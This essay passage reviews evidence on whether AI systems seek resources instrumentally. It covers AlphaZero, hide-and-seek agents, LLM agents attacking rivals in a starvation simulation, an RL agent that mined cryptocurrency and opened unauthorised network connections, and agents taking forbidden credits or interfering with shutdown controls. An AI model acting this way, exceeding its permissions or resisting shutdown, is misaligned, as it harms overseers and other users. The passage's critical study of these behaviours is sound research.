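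AlphaZero's self-play differs from natural selection because training changes a single network, with newer copies replacing older ones every 1,000 steps. In Levins and Lewontin's terms, the change is transformational. But the trained system does resemble an evolved animal in one respect. The network assigns a high value to a queen without calculating what the queen is for, much as a hungry animal values food, while the search calculates whether keeping the queen would help in the position at hand. AlphaZero therefore has something like a built-in drive, as well as a planner that can overrule it.

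In chess, having more material usually helps a player win. In antichess, a variant in which a player wins by losing every piece, AlphaZero's training method should teach a program to give its pieces away. AlphaZero's behaviour supports Omohundro's claim that a system should get more resources if they would help, but it doesn't show how many goals more resources would help with.

Later work confirms that AlphaZero learned things about chess that it couldn't have copied from humans. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, extracted new chess concepts from the network, and tested whether four leading grandmasters could understand and apply them.

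### Boxes, ramps and rivals

The agents in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) had to find and secure useful objects, whereas chess players start with all their pieces. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move objects or lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

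The hiders earned 1 point at each step when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Players were penalized for leaving the play area, but neither team earned anything for touching an object. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and neither team scored.

At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. After another 10 million games, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their shelter.

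Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at this point. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box beneath it. The hiders then learned to lock every box, including the ones they weren't using.

Boxes and ramps are the resources of this game. The hiders secured even those they had no use for, so that the seekers couldn't use them. Keeping resources from rivals is one of Omohundro's reasons for claiming them early. The hiders did this during the preparation phase, when it brought them no reward. Like the system that stops producing to build capacity, they accepted a delay for a better result later.

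Locking objects took time that the hiders also needed for building. Teams of one or two often couldn't lock all the boxes, while teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more than a single hider. The results also depended on capability, since runs trained on much smaller batches of experience never converged. A weaker learner might therefore have appeared not to seek ramps.

The agents weren't directly rewarded for using tools, but tools were decisive in the game. The agents also faced rivals throughout training, so the experiment can't show what they would have secured without competition. It is good evidence that competition can teach a system to take control of resources without natural selection, but weak evidence about what a lone planner would do. The hiders also couldn't build up a stock of resources over time, because every game started afresh.

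### Language models that can starve

Neither AlphaZero nor the hiders learned from human text. A language model, by contrast, first learns to predict enormous amounts of it. Developers then train the model further, and it can act as an agent if software turns its replies into actions.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight large language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still, and gains 50 when it reaches a food source. An agent with 150 units can reproduce, and one that runs out of energy dies. The prompt explains these rules without giving the agent a goal.

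The agents gathered food anyway. In one experiment with plentiful food, most GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced as soon as they had about 150 units, though a minority first built up much larger reserves. In another, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, but GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in 16.7% of trials.

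All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each comes from six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the original prompt and one of six with the added sentence. Even if the sentence had no effect, randomly dividing those twelve results between the two prompts would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression may have been a genuine survival instinct. A simpler explanation is that the model was continuing the kind of story the prompt suggested. The prompt contains no instruction to survive, but it includes the words "you die" for when energy runs out and states that an agent can "attack and kill" others to get theirs. The researchers report similar behaviour in preliminary runs with milder words for attacking, so the behaviour doesn't seem to depend on that wording alone,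 but the rest of the prompt still describes a struggle to stay alive.

In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure to the north. GPT-4o complied in every trial when the way was safe, but in a third of trials when it had to cross poison that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions. The drop in GPT-4o's compliance is hard to interpret, because an agent that stopped at the poison might have been protecting itself for its own sake or might have expected to die before it reached the treasure.

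Masumori and Ikegami's explanation is that evolution has shaped how people write about decisions, and that models learn these patterns from the text. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. It would mean that a language model can get the tendency from evolved creatures without having evolved itself, which fits the third view better than the first.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how they trained an agent called ROME to carry out computing tasks over many steps. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. The agent worked inside sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems.

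ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) reports that Alibaba's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers checked their training logs and found that the alerts coincided with times when the AI agent being trained was running code. The agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

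The researchers write in the technical report that no prompt had asked for any of this and that the agent's tasks didn't require it. They call the events "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". Both passages appear in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*.

The evidence comes from Alibaba's own firewall and logs. It is reasonably good evidence that the mining happened, because the team had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing failure, but much weaker evidence about why. If the tasks didn't need the mining, it is unclear what goal it served. A planner would mine cryptocurrency if it expected to spend the proceeds on something that improved its results, and nothing in these accounts suggests that ROME expected this. The mining also diverted computing power from training. The agent could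 have stumbled on mining while trying out commands, or reproduced something common in the human-written code it had learned from.

Before treating the incident as evidence for the first view, we would want to know whether the agent mined more often when money could help with its task. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

Reinforcement learning is the part of training that most resembles giving a system a goal. If resource-seeking comes from having goals, one might expect reinforcement learning to increase instrumental behaviour. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues asked whether it does so in language models and created InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios, to study the question.

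In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these scenarios to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly released model. Its developers trained it first to imitate example answers, then to produce answers that people or other models would prefer, and finally, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning.

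| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

More than half of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is probably partly luck, because it is the highest of many readings and the readings on either side are 34.2% and 38.2%. The later fall is better supported because it continues through several versions. A larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end.

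Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checkable problems give a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. That seems right, and it fits the conditional form of the first view. When a model solves a mathematics problem by itself in one sitting, as with a coding task due in ten minutes, there are few resources to gather and no time to use them.

The measurements are rough, though. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and several kinds of deception, but have no separate category for gathering resources. The model also only described what it would do. A model that has learned to answer briefly and correctly may stop describing schemes without becoming less likely to carry them out.

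### When the shortcut stops being useful

A more informative experiment gave language models real tools and varied whether taking a resource would help. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built seven office-like computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent must keep a cloud service running on too small a budget and can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it can run a job from an account with more computing power than its own. Other shortcuts involve interfering with shutdown controls or keeping hidden notes.

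Ten models did every task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked the state of the system afterwards to see what the agent had done, so the main results didn't depend on grading by another model. The researchers decided two cases by hand. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

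The differences between versions are more interesting than the overall rate. The differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report imply the following counts:

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
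| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |

The comparison between the allowed shortcuts resembles Dickinson's test with rats. The rules permit the shortcut in both versions, but when it no longer helps with the task, the agents almost entirely stop taking it. An agent that was acting out a story about a greedy machine, or had absorbed a general liking for credits and computing power, would have less reason to stop. The result suggests that the models took credits and computing power because they were useful. It can't show that models with very different final goals would do the same, because every agent was trying to complete its assigned task.

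Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the approved procedure raised the rate from 2% to 18%. Most agents still left the task unfinished. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was short of credits and stopped. GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team. This is only one run, but the fourth view would predict that behavior for a task that needs a fixed amount.

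In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. An agent can therefore leave a useful resource alone if it has an acceptable alternative or if the prohibition is clear enough.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) tested whether language models go beyond what their task requires when made administrators of a simulated Linux computer. They watched for five kinds of behaviour, including acquiring resources and protecting themselves. After correcting their counts against human judgments, they estimated that each model sought power in between 0 and about 5% of cases. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, their method detected it every time, so it is unlikely to have missed obvious cases, though it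 could miss subtle ones. Other failures were more pronounced, such as satisfying the letter of a task while missing its purpose.

These low rates are evidence against the idea that any capable system with a goal will start accumulating whatever it can reach. They don't refute the first view, because an administrator with a short list of jobs and enough disk space has little use for more.

### Borrowed motives and trained restraint

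Language models are a poor test of the third view because they learn from human writing. A model that hoards may have copied people who hoard, while one that doesn't may have copied people who think hoarding is wrong, or its developers may have trained it to be considerate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's generosity in the starving world could have come from either source, so it is weak evidence about what a planner with no such training would do.

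A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Their tasks look much more like ordinary work than a grid of starving agents does.

AlphaZero and the hiders did not learn from human writing, but their designers chose games that reward gathering, because pieces and boxes help a player win. Both experiments therefore show that systems with no evolutionary history can learn to use what is useful. This distinguishes the first view from the strongest form of the third, but not from the fourth, because the first and fourth both predict that a system will secure resources that help it win.

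### A better experiment

An experiment to separate those two would need to change the goal and keep the world the same. Suppose researchers trained agents from scratch, with no human text, to paint tiles in a simulated world. Painting would use fuel, which the agents could collect and store. Some agents would earn reward for painting exactly 20 tiles, and others for every tile they painted. If both groups stored as much fuel as they could carry, that would support the broad form of the first view. If the 20-tile group stopped at enough fuel for 20 tiles, plus a small reserve, that would support the fourth view.

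The same world could test several other points:

| Change to the world | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Paint no longer needs fuel | Whether agents gather for a reason or from habit |
| Fuel takes longer to collect | How much they will give up to get it |
| Each run ends sooner, or may end at any time | Whether they store less when they have less time to use it |
| Rivals compete for the fuel, or are absent | Whether gathering depends on competition |
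| Agents copy themselves with small changes | Whether selection adds gathering that the goal doesn't explain |

It would be best to make the first change both before and after training, because a learned habit of collecting fuel could show up only if the change came after training.

Researchers could also choose the agents' goals at random and count how many lead to gathering resources. They could test Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the goal an agent learns is a random one among those consistent with its training by training a hundred agents on the same tasks, then moving them all to a new world where those goals would lead to different behavior.

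With language models, the most useful change would be to reword the prompt, calling energy "tokens" and death "leaving the grid", while keeping the rules of the starving world the same. A model that was planning should behave much as before, but one that was following a familiar story might not. Six trials would be too few, because an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 50% and 20% would take about 40 trials of each wording.
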